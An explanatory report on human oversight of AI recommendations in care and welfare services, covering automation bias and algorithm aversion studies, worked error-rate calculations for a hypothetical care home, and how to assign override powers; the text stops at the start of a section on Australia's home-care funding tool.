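# Human oversight of AI in care and welfare services, and how to make overseers check its recommendations

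## What these systems decide and what it means to oversee them

Care homes, home-care agencies, health insurers and welfare departments use software to help settle questions that their staff used to settle alone: how much care a person gets, how many carers work a shift, when a patient goes home, and who needs a visit during the night. Some of this software follows rules written by officials or managers. Some is what people now usually call artificial intelligence (AI), which works from patterns in data. The organisation that runs the software will usually say that a person oversees it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's behaviour or its effects. However, some of the people described below supervise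 a system whose results they cannot change.

An overseer is a person whose job includes checking a system's outputs and correcting the wrong ones. A recommendation is an output that takes effect only if a person accepts it, while a decision takes effect by itself. An override is an overseer's replacement of the system's output with a different one. Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers are expected to be able to do more than override outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the expected abilities, including interpreting outputs, intervening while the system runs, and reversing or disregarding an output.

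Whether an output is a recommendation or a decision depends on what happens when nobody acts. A rota proposed by software is a recommendation if it stays a draft until the manager signs it, but a decision if it takes effect at six o'clock unless she objects, whatever the vendor calls it. Alerts are a mixed case. An alert is a recommendation to go and look, because a nurse can ignore it. But when a sensor misses a fall, no alert sounds and nobody goes, which has the same effect as a decision not to send anyone.

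Companies in this sector tend to say that their products make recommendations and leave decisions to staff. Owen Hammond, chief executive of the US nursing-home operator Cascadia Healthcare, says in Skilled Nursing News' *‘A Low-Margin Game’* (2026) that AI is there to inform staff and will never take away their ability to decide. Julia Rizhevsky of PointClickCare, which sells record-keeping software to care homes, says in Senior Housing News' *3 Steps to Take in Q4 2026 For AI Success in 2027* (2026) that the software may flag a risk or suggest a step, but the caregiver determines the action. Whether these statements of intent hold in a given care home depends on whether staff have the time and standing to refuse a recommendation.

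### What the software decides

In Australia, software sets the level of subsidised home care for older people. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has sorted applicants into one of eight funding classes. The assessor who interviewed the applicant may change the class only in a few predefined circumstances, as Davy explains in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The tool's output is therefore a decision under the definitions above.

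Care providers can use AI for staffing in both home care and residential homes. *At-Home Care Providers Face High-Stakes Learning Curves With Agentic AI* (Home Health Care News, 2026) reports that TheKey, which provides home care across 29 US states and Canada, is rolling out a scheduling product that the company expects to help find cover when a carer calls in sick. SeniorCRE (2026), a vendor, sells residential operators software that it says forecasts unfilled shifts 7 to 21 days ahead and can cut spending on agency staff by 40% or more. The 40% figure is the vendor's own target, from a press release, but it shows that buyers want lower labour costs, a motive to keep in mind when the software recommends a smaller shift. Understaffed shifts can cause severe harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 716* records the death of a resident who fell and lay unattended for over two hours at a home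 run by Brookdale, a US chain whose staffing algorithm reportedly left its buildings short of carers.

Insurers, as well as care homes, make decisions about length of stay. In the United States, naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need, for instance in rehabilitation after a fracture. The tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients still needed.

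Some nursing homes use AI to monitor residents. Signature HealthCARE, a US operator, has installed motion sensors in rooms in 20 of its buildings. A worker in Louisville, Kentucky, watches eight to ten residents at once, some of them in another state. When the system alerts her that a resident is trying to get up, she can speak to the resident through the device or phone the nurse on the floor. At Trilogy, another operator, about 300 residents wear a chest sensor, and a nurse gets an alert when a resident's temperature stays two degrees above its usual level for about an hour. Skilled Nursing News' *Fall Detection, Audits* (2026) describes both systems and reports the operators' claims of 80% fewer falls at Signature and 60% fewer hospitalisations at Trilogy. The companies' own chief nurses gave these figures at a trade conference. Without a comparison group, the figures cannot show how much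 of the change the software caused.

Other products analyse sound or written notes. Resthaven, a non-profit in Michigan, has installed plug-in audio devices. According to the vendor's press release, *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026), these check for more than 100 signs of trouble, from falls to emotional distress. PointClickCare's Chart Advisor searches staff notes and flags possible falls, pressure injuries, use of psychotropic drugs and residents who may have left the building unsupervised.

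There is less evidence about AI in medication rounds and building systems. PointClickCare has announced a feature that compares a medication order with the pharmacy's directions before staff confirm the order, but Senior Housing News described it in November 2026 as not yet released. A search found no documented case of AI controlling heating or door locks at a care home.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

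These systems differ in how they reach an output, and the difference affects how an overseer could find a mistake.

A fixed-rule algorithm applies instructions that people wrote. The Australian tool turns an assessor's answers into scores and the scores into a funding class, and the health department says it uses no machine learning. Trilogy's temperature alert is also a fixed threshold, as its chief nurse describes it, although the company refers to predictive analytics. If a rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for everyone it applies to, so someone who understands one error can find the others. This only helps people who can read the rules, and Davy notes that the Australian government has not released the specifications.

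A learned model works from past cases rather than written rules. For example, it derives from those cases how much a particular movement in bed should count towards an alert. Such a model will tend to do worst with people who resemble few of the cases it learned from. ConsumerAffairs' *Clinicians explore using artificial intelligence to support home care*, a summary of three reports by the US National Council on Aging, warns of this for people with disabilities, some ethnic groups and residents of rural areas. Because there is no written rule to check for faults, an overseer has to notice when the output does not fit the person concerned.

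An AI agent carries out the task itself. Home Health Care News, drawing on a definition from Stanford University, describes agentic AI as systems that can interpret goals, plan, use tools and act with full or partial autonomy. While a forecasting model might predict that Thursday night will be one carer short, an agent could also message six carers, take the first who agrees and change the rota. Greg Leighton, a lawyer who advises health companies, told the outlet that a provider which moves to agents is "putting your operational risk in the hands of the tool". He recommends that companies work through their compliance problems with simpler generative AI first.

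Home-care companies have nonetheless begun to use agents. Cera is introducing almost 1,000 of them across a workforce of 10,000 for recruitment, care coordination and last-minute staffing, Digital Health reported in January (*Cera launches AI agents to automate home care*, 2026). In nursing homes, the plans are for office work. The operator CarDon wants its accountants and other desk staff to build their own agents (Skilled Nursing News, *‘Pressure Release Valve’*, 2026). A limited search of English-language sources found no AI agent that manages a whole care facility, but one may exist, particularly outside the English-speaking countries. The closest example is in ordinary rental housing, where EliseAI launched an agent in September 2026 intended to handle all property operations, from leasing enquiries to repair orders (Russo, *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo*, 2026).

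Many of the best documented failures in care and welfare come from fixed-rule systems, so their lessons may not fully apply to AI. Davy argues that the problems depend on whether people can see how a tool works, whether professionals may use their judgement, and whether anyone answers for the result, not on whether the tool counts as AI. This seems right about authority, since an assessor without the power to override a number cannot change it, whether a rule or a neural network produced it. It holds less well for finding errors, because a learned model has no rule to inspect, and an agent may have gone wrong several actions before anyone sees the outcome.

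### Approving, watching or reviewing afterwards

A person can oversee any of these systems in three ways. She can approve each output before it takes effect. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, uses a version of this in WISeR, a pilot that has run in six states since January 2026. Software helps review requests for certain treatments, and the agency says licensed clinicians make every decision to refuse payment, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. She can also monitor the system as it runs and intervene when something looks wrong, which is roughly what the workers in Louisville do. Or she can review its results afterwards. Australia's health department corrects some funding classes this way when an older person asks it to, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 such requests by mid-2026.

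The technical literature speaks of a human in the loop, on the loop and over the loop, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weakness of each. A human in the loop approves every output. This is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A human on the loop watches the system, which takes less work but relies on vigilance, and vigilance fades. A human over the loop reviews overall results, which is possible at any volume, but learns late of harm to an individual. The work therefore advises combining the three according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. By that standard, much of what happens in a care home would qualify for case-by-case approval, which would create the high volume that leads to rubber-stamping.

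Some theorists would not call the person who approves an output an overseer. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes people by their causal role. Someone whose contribution is required for the process to produce any output is part of that process, while an overseer is outside the normal chain, prepared to monitor it and able to step in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains why this matters in practice. To assess a system, a person needs judgement that is at least partly independent of it, and working inside the process weakens that independence. On this view, an attentive watcher may well protect residents better than a clerk who approves everything. The broader use of "overseer" still suits care work, because the nurse who must approve an output is often the only person in a position to check it, though her signature alone is not evidence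 that she did.

Agents make it harder for a person to approve every action in advance. An agent that fills a shift may take dozens of small actions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each one impossible by construction. Someone watching the agent therefore needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, and someone reviewing its work later needs a record of what it did, not only of what it predicted. Managers can still approve some actions in advance. A home could let an agent send messages freely but require a manager's approval before it leaves a shift below its planned staffing level.

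### Four conditions for effective oversight

None of the three positions guarantees that the overseer makes a difference. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They identify four conditions and define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets them all.

For example, staffing software proposes two carers tonight for a floor that normally has three. Two is too few because a resident came back from hospital this afternoon and now needs two people to turn her every few hours. While they turn her, nobody is free for the other residents. The duty manager has to accept or change the recommendation.

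The first condition is causal power, meaning that she must be able to make a change that affects the risk. Suppose she adds a third carer and the system removes the extra shift an hour later because it exceeds the budget. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because she can enter the change but it does nothing for the residents.

She also needs epistemic access, which they define as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". She must know enough to recognise the risk and a way to avert it, though her knowledge need not be perfect. If her screen shows only the number two and a confidence score, and the news from the hospital is in a paper handover note upstairs, she will accept the recommendation in good faith.

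Self-control means that she can choose any option open to her and carry it through. Here she has the authority and has read the note, but she is in the fourteenth hour of a double shift, two call bells are ringing, and she taps through the evening's recommendations to clear the screen. The paper's examples of what can weaken self-control include severe lack of sleep and a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

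The last requirement is fitting intentions, which means that the manager must want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight. She may see the problem, have the power to solve it and be alert, yet still accept two carers because her appraisal next month depends on staffing costs. Sterz and colleagues discuss such role conflicts, which arise when one person both oversees a system and has to meet goals that the system serves.

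The residents get two carers in every version, and the log may look much the same, but the remedies are very different. A course on the limits of AI might help a manager who did not know what to look for, but it would not help one whose changes the system discards.

The conditions also help determine who is to blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A manager who could not change the rota, or could not have known about the resident, is therefore not responsible for the result merely because the home named her as the overseer.

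The person who knows the relevant facts may not have the power to act on them. For example, the night nurse knows who came back from hospital, but a regional manager can authorise a third carer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) observes that oversight may be spread across individuals, layers of management and organisations, and that effective oversight may often require this. Neither the nurse nor the manager can oversee the system effectively alone, but they can do so together if the nurse can reach the manager before the shift begins.

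The account is a conceptual analysis and did not measure whether overseers who meet the four conditions catch more errors than others do. It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and does not define how much is enough in a given setting. It is most useful for locating a fault, and later researchers have used it that way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the same four conditions to the design of jobs and screens.

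### An example home

A hypothetical care home with 60 beds illustrates the scale of these demands. Its software issues 200 recommendations a day about staffing, checks on residents, care plans and medication. At an assumed error rate of 2%, which is not taken from any real product, 4 recommendations are wrong each day, or 1,460 a year. Twenty of the 200 concern matters where a mistake could cause serious harm. If errors are spread evenly across all recommendations, an average of 0.4 of those 20 will be wrong each day, or two every five days.

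If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 200 daily recommendations takes ten hours, which is longer than one person's full shift. Checking only the 20 dangerous ones takes a manageable hour, but leaves the other 180, with an average of 3.6 errors among them, to somebody who watches or reviews afterwards. This approach also depends on the home correctly identifying which recommendations are dangerous. For example, staff may class a reduced night check as harmless when it puts the resident at risk of a fall.

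### Why residents seldom correct the errors

Care home residents often cannot report a system's mistakes the way a bank customer can report a wrong charge. One reason is that they never see its recommendations. A resident whose carer comes late has no way of knowing whether the cause is software, a sick colleague or bad luck.

She also depends on the same staff for washing, meals and help to the toilet, so she may feel that complaining puts this help at risk. If she has dementia, she may not remember that someone used to look in at ten o'clock, and staff may put her protest down to her illness. If she cannot leave the building, she cannot easily consult an adviser or switch to another provider. Fear of reprisal is harder to document. Australia's new Aged Care Act includes a right to raise complaints "free from retribution", according to Shepp Adviser's *New Aged Care Act*. This suggests that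 lawmakers took the fear seriously, but it doesn't show how often reprisals happen.

Insurance figures suggest that people rarely challenge a result, even a formal refusal. Private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed about 12% of the denials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The plans reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials. For denials tied to nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate cannot be applied to all denials, but many wrong refusals may still have gone unchallenged.

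As an illustration, if the challenge rate in the example home were 12%, residents would contest about one of the eight wrong recommendations that the software issues every two days. At 0.2%, they would contest one every four months.

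## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

If residents contest so few wrong recommendations, staff have to find the rest. But people who work with a reliable system tend to check it less over time, even when they know it can be wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

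*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias produces in clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the system did not prompt her.

Suppose software reviews three weeks of motion data and recommends cutting a resident's night visits from four to one, because she lies still and seems to sleep soundly. That morning, the nurse who must approve the change saw a red patch on the resident's heel, which can be the start of a pressure injury. A resident who lies still all night with a sore heel needs more visits. The nurse approves the change anyway, which is an error of commission.

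An error of omission could happen with a resident who wears a chest sensor that alerts staff if his temperature rises. A carer notices that he has left his lunch and seems muddled. Both can be signs of infection, and older people can have a serious infection without a fever. But the carer gets no alert, so she assumes he is well and does not call the nurse.

Requiring a nurse to approve the system's recommendations gives her a chance to stop a wrong recommendation, but not to catch an infection the system misses, because then there is no recommendation to review. To find missed infections, someone has to check the residents in person. At three minutes each, checking 60 residents takes three hours, and the home may have bought the sensors to avoid such rounds.

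### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments with automated systems and decision aids, gives the standard account of why checking lapses. It links automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than it needs, and explains both through attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one. If the system has been right for weeks, the person has little reason to watch it and attends to the work that will not get done without them.

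On this account, a lapse in checking can be a sensible use of attention rather than a sign of laziness. A night nurse with two call bells ringing and a medication round to finish has good reason to tap "accept" without checking when the system's last 40 recommendations were right. This works on most nights, but it also means she will accept a wrong recommendation when one appears.

Parasuraman and Manzey found the effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple instruction does not remove them. This is a problem for care providers, because telling staff to be more vigilant costs little and is an obvious response to a missed error. A reminder does not reduce a nurse's other tasks or help her work out which recommendations to doubt.

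Their review is older than today's language models, which give advice in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

People also learn from daily experience to check less. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, 98 of every 100 skipped checks make no difference. The other two may come to light weeks later, as a fall or a pressure injury that nobody connects with the approved recommendation. Even a nurse who checks carefully gets little useful feedback. If she checks 50 recommendations, she has a 36% chance of finding no errors when the error rate is 2%, and a 90% chance when it is 0.2%, so finding none is weak evidence that the system has the lower rate.

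### The cost of finding one error

The time a home spends to find one error depends on three quantities:

minutes per error found = minutes per check ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers notice and correct. We assume for now that every check is perfect, so the catch rate is 100%. In the example home, a check takes three minutes and 2% of recommendations are wrong, so staff must make 50 checks on average to find one error, which takes 2.5 hours. If the vendor improves the software until only 0.2% of recommendations are wrong, finding one error takes 500 checks on average, or 25 hours.

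| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per day, out of 200 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Checks needed to find one error | 50 | 500 |
| Staff time to find one error | 150 minutes | 25 hours |
| Average gap between errors among the 20 dangerous recommendations | 2.5 days | 25 days |

The manager has to take these hours from something else. Suppose an ordinary uncaught error, such as a badly planned laundry run or a shift that needs rearranging, takes staff six hours to put right. At a 2% error rate, it is worth spending two and a half hours of checking to prevent it. At 0.2%, preventing it takes 25 hours, so a manager who tells her staff to stop checking such recommendations is making a reasonable choice. Most people would still think it worth spending 25 hours to prevent a broken hip, so the 20 recommendations that could cause serious harm should be treated differently. But staff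 see all the recommendations in one list, and a habit of accepting the harmless ones can easily spread to the dangerous ones.

Reduced scrutiny can cancel out the benefit of better software. If a home's software makes 200 recommendations a day and 2% are wrong, staff who catch 90% of the errors miss 0.4 a day. If improved software is wrong only 0.2% of the time but nobody checks it, 0.4 errors a day still get through, so residents are no safer even though the software makes a tenth as many errors. This is an extreme case. Staff who still caught half of the remaining errors would miss only 0.2 a day, half as many as before.

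The danger is greater if the software later gets worse. If an update or a new type of resident pushes the error rate back up to 2%, staff who stopped checking when the software was good will miss all four errors a day, ten times as many as they missed before the vendor improved the product. Without checks, they may not find out for some time.

So far the calculation has assumed that anyone who checks a wrong recommendation will notice the error, which may not be true. In visual search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people miss a target more often when it appears rarely. Reading a care recommendation is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ. But if something similar happens, more accurate software leaves checkers with fewer errors to find and makes them more likely to miss those that remain. If they caught only 50% of errors at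 an error rate of 0.2%, finding one would take 50 hours.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. Much of the recent work is on doctors using machine-learning models. It covers errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, because each participant receives a wrong suggestion and can accept or reject it.

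*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Its suggested ratings were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

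Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found a much stronger protective effect of training level, with an odds ratio of 0.09. It involved only about 20 trainee radiologists, who read written case descriptions instead of images, so the figure is uncertain. The Dratsch experiment opened with a run of correct answers, much as a care home's trial of a product might. If staff check everything for the first month and find nothing wrong, they may start the second month trusting the product too much.

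Language models have similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations were free of errors, but the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into three of the other group's six recommendations.

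The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. The first group also ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second.

The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but the trial's design can't fully separate bias from ignorance. A physician who does not know the answer will do better with correct advice than with wrong advice, even if she weighs both carefully. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have got these cases right alone. It also had no group without the training, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, but not whether the training reduced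 it.

Other work suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI support lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

To see whether people abandon correct answers after receiving advice, researchers need to know what each person thought beforehand. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The physicians then saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited from the medical literature, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

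With the model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer in 31 and gave it up in 17. Chanda and colleagues argue that this is not blind deference, since someone with full automation bias would have given up the right answer almost every time.

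When physicians thought that none of the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 2 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they abandoned it in 15 of 23. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the level of support at random, so the cases with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. Even so, the result gives grounds to doubt that displaying a reason beside each recommendation will keep staff alert. For example, a care recommendation might come with the note "slept through on 19 of the last 21 nights", which is true and relevant but would not help staff notice a sore heel.

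*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of how the AI had reached its output did not eliminate the effect.

### Overseers who agree with the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with far more people, 1,411 bank and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, and did not find general deference. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which concerned lending and hiring. Care services face the same question of whether a human overseer will stop a system from treating some groups worse than others.

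The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, as a test of work effort, and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. The team trained models on the results. The "generic" models included gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

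Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. One group had no AI, one saw grades from a fair model and one saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, despite the warning. They had tended to favour women without AI, but with the generic model their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The gender gap disappeared with the fair model. However, in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that bias by nationality remained.

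These professionals often didn't follow the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The AI still changed who got the job. A small push can matter when it always goes in the same direction. If software makes each manager slightly less likely to choose a woman, women as a group lose out, even though no manager has simply done as the software recommended. A care provider that looks only for staff who accept every recommendation could miss this kind of harm.

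Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why they did not resist more. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, describe selective adherence, in which people follow algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They found no general deference to algorithms. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report a related pattern among frontline public officials, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

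In a care home, selective adherence might occur when software recommends giving low priority to calls from a resident with dementia who often calls out at night. A carer who believes that people with dementia call out for no reason would accept this at once, but might question the same recommendation for a resident who used to be a headmaster. The carer would appear to be an active overseer because she sometimes disagrees with the software, but she would never correct its errors about people with dementia.

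The evidence from the Joint Research Centre only partly supports this idea. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. However, their analysis also shows that the professionals' preferences influenced choices just as strongly in the group that had no AI. The software in this experiment therefore did not strengthen people's existing prejudices, but overseeing it gave them another opportunity to act on them. A home that wants to know whether its overseers correct unfair recommendations has to compare their decisions for different groups of residents.

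### Rejecting good advice

Overseers can also fail by rejecting recommendations that are right. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers in its study largely ignored the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this result algorithm aversion, meaning a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm. Most of the overseers would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

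In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The median scores were 76% and 74%, not a statistically significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who did not have it, so the physicians who had it gained little of its advantage.

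The physicians may have asked the model poor questions, or not asked at all, rather than read good advice and rejected it. GPT-4 is also an old model now. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but physicians using AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Chanda and colleagues provide a more direct measure because they recorded what physicians did after reading correct advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right. The physicians adopted the correct answer in 110 of these and did not adopt it in the other 61, or about 36%. They gave in to bad advice about 35% of the time. As a group, they had trouble telling good advice from bad, rather than being too trusting or too suspicious overall.

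This distinction matters for improving oversight because making staff more sceptical will reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The citations in that study produced roughly this trade-off. When physicians saw supporting evidence, they adopted 77% of correct advice but resisted only 35% of wrong advice. When they saw none, they adopted 34% of correct advice and resisted 92% of wrong advice. Paying attention to the citations was still reasonable, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support and on 66% of the others. But an overseer needs better information about the individual case to reduce both errors together.

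Overseers who reject correct recommendations can do more harm than they prevent, because correct recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. In the example home, 196 of each day's 200 recommendations are right. Suppose a suspicious team catches all four errors but also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations and replaces them with something worse. That causes about ten bad results a day, compared with four if the team had accepted everything. Some of the rejected recommendations might have been to check on a resident who was about to fall.

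False alerts encourage this kind of rejection. If a bed sensor sounds every time a resident turns over, staff will learn to finish what they are doing before checking on the resident. On the same shift, a nurse may ignore a sensor that is often wrong and accept a staffing recommendation without reading it because such recommendations are usually right.

### From the laboratory to the night shift

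These experiments show that competent professionals follow wrong advice and reject good advice, but they do not show how often this happens in a care home at night, partly because they included so many errors. The trial in Pakistan put mistakes in half of the cases where the flawed group could see advice, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 12 of 40. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen people, but a participant who notices one absurd suggestion has reason to check the next more carefully. A nurse whose software is wrong 2% of the time may go several shifts without seeing an obvious error. If rare errors are harder to notice, as rare targets are in visual search, she may do worse than the physicians did.

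The working conditions differ too. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes and one task, while a nurse on a twelve-hour night shift has to handle call bells, medication and paperwork, perhaps alongside an agency colleague who does not know the building. Parasuraman and Manzey find that complacency occurs when tasks compete for attention, so a study using written cases in a quiet session probably understates it.

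Checking is also harder in a care home than in a written case, where all the facts are on one page. The nurse may have to walk to another floor, wake somebody or find a handover note. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, which is a concern for any home where care assistants work at night without a senior nurse on the floor.

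Other differences favour the nurse. She may have known the resident for two years and can notice that he looks unwell before she can say why, which a physician reading a written case cannot do. She is also caring for a real person and may lose her job if she gets it wrong, whereas a volunteer with a fictitious patient risks very little. The laboratory figures could therefore overstate how readily she would accept a recommendation that she has reason to doubt.

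Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, but narrower in scope. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. However, the comparison tests for a consistent change across many notes, so it would probably miss a doctor who used her own judgement on 49 patients and followed a wrong suggestion on the fiftieth.

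## Giving the overseer the power to change the result

Noticing an error protects a resident only if somebody can change the result before it does harm. A policy that "staff may override the system" is too vague to use during a night shift, because it leaves open which staff may override which recommendations, and how fast. The manager has to decide this beforehand.

### Sorting recommendations by harm, reversibility and time

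A care home can sort recommendations by type before any arrive. For each type, it should ask how badly a mistake could hurt a resident, whether staff could undo it, and how long they would have before the harm began. Severity determines how much effort the home should put into oversight, while reversibility and time determine who needs the power to intervene. If harm could begin within minutes, whoever is in the room must have that power, even the most junior carer. If staff could not undo the result, as when a resident gives up their place and moves elsewhere, a second person should agree before staff act on the recommendation.

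Staff usually need to override a recommendation some time before it takes effect, because the change takes time to carry out. Suppose that at 4 p.m. the software proposes two carers for a shift starting at 10 p.m., and the agency needs three hours to send someone. The nurse then has until 7 p.m. to act. If the only manager who can approve the cost doesn't read her messages until the next morning, the home has no working override for night staffing, even if its policy provides for one.

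In the example home, 20 of the 200 daily recommendations could cause serious harm. Suppose that 6 of them concern the next few minutes, 12 concern the coming shift and 2 concern lasting changes to someone's care. The manager might assign the power to change them like this:

| Recommendation | Per day | Who may change it | How fast | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next few minutes, such as a fall alert marked low priority or a medicine due now | 6 | Whoever is with the resident | At once, telling the nurse afterwards | The carer goes to look, or holds the dose and calls the nurse |
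| Coming shift, such as tonight's staffing or fewer night checks | 12 | The nurse in charge | While a change can still take effect; if the on-call manager does not answer within 30 minutes, the nurse's decision stands | The existing level of care continues |
| Lasting change, such as a discharge or a permanent cut in a care plan | 2 | A registered nurse and the manager together, after talking to the resident | Within three working days | The existing care continues |
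| No serious harm expected | 180 | Any member of staff it affects | When convenient | The recommendation stands |

At an error rate of 2%, there would be a wrong recommendation about the next few minutes roughly every eight days, one about the coming shift every four days, and one about a lasting change every 25 days. Lasting changes need more than a three-minute check. If staff spend half an hour on each, checking the day's 20 dangerous recommendations takes 1 hour 54 minutes instead of one hour.

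The home can also make it easier to add care than to remove it. A nurse who wrongly adds a night check wastes a few minutes, while one who wrongly cancels a check may leave a fallen resident on the floor until morning. So a nurse could add a check alone but need a colleague's agreement to cancel one. This rule does not work everywhere. A larger dose of a sedative is not safer than a smaller one, and waking a resident every hour harms them.

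The change then has to last. The home can require the software to keep an override until a named person ends it, which prevents Sterz and colleagues' pseudo-option, where the system quietly removes the added shift. The nurse in charge also needs permission to pay for an agency shift. An AI agent may have messaged six carers before she objects, so she must be able to stop it, and somebody has to undo what it has already done. If the same mistake keeps appearing, a senior person should be able to switch off that type of recommendation so that staff don't have to correct it one resident at a time.

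### Australia's home-care funding tool

Australia set up a national system that gives overseers few of these powers. The Integrated Assessment Tool uses fixed rules to set how much subsidised home care an older person gets under the Support at Home programme.

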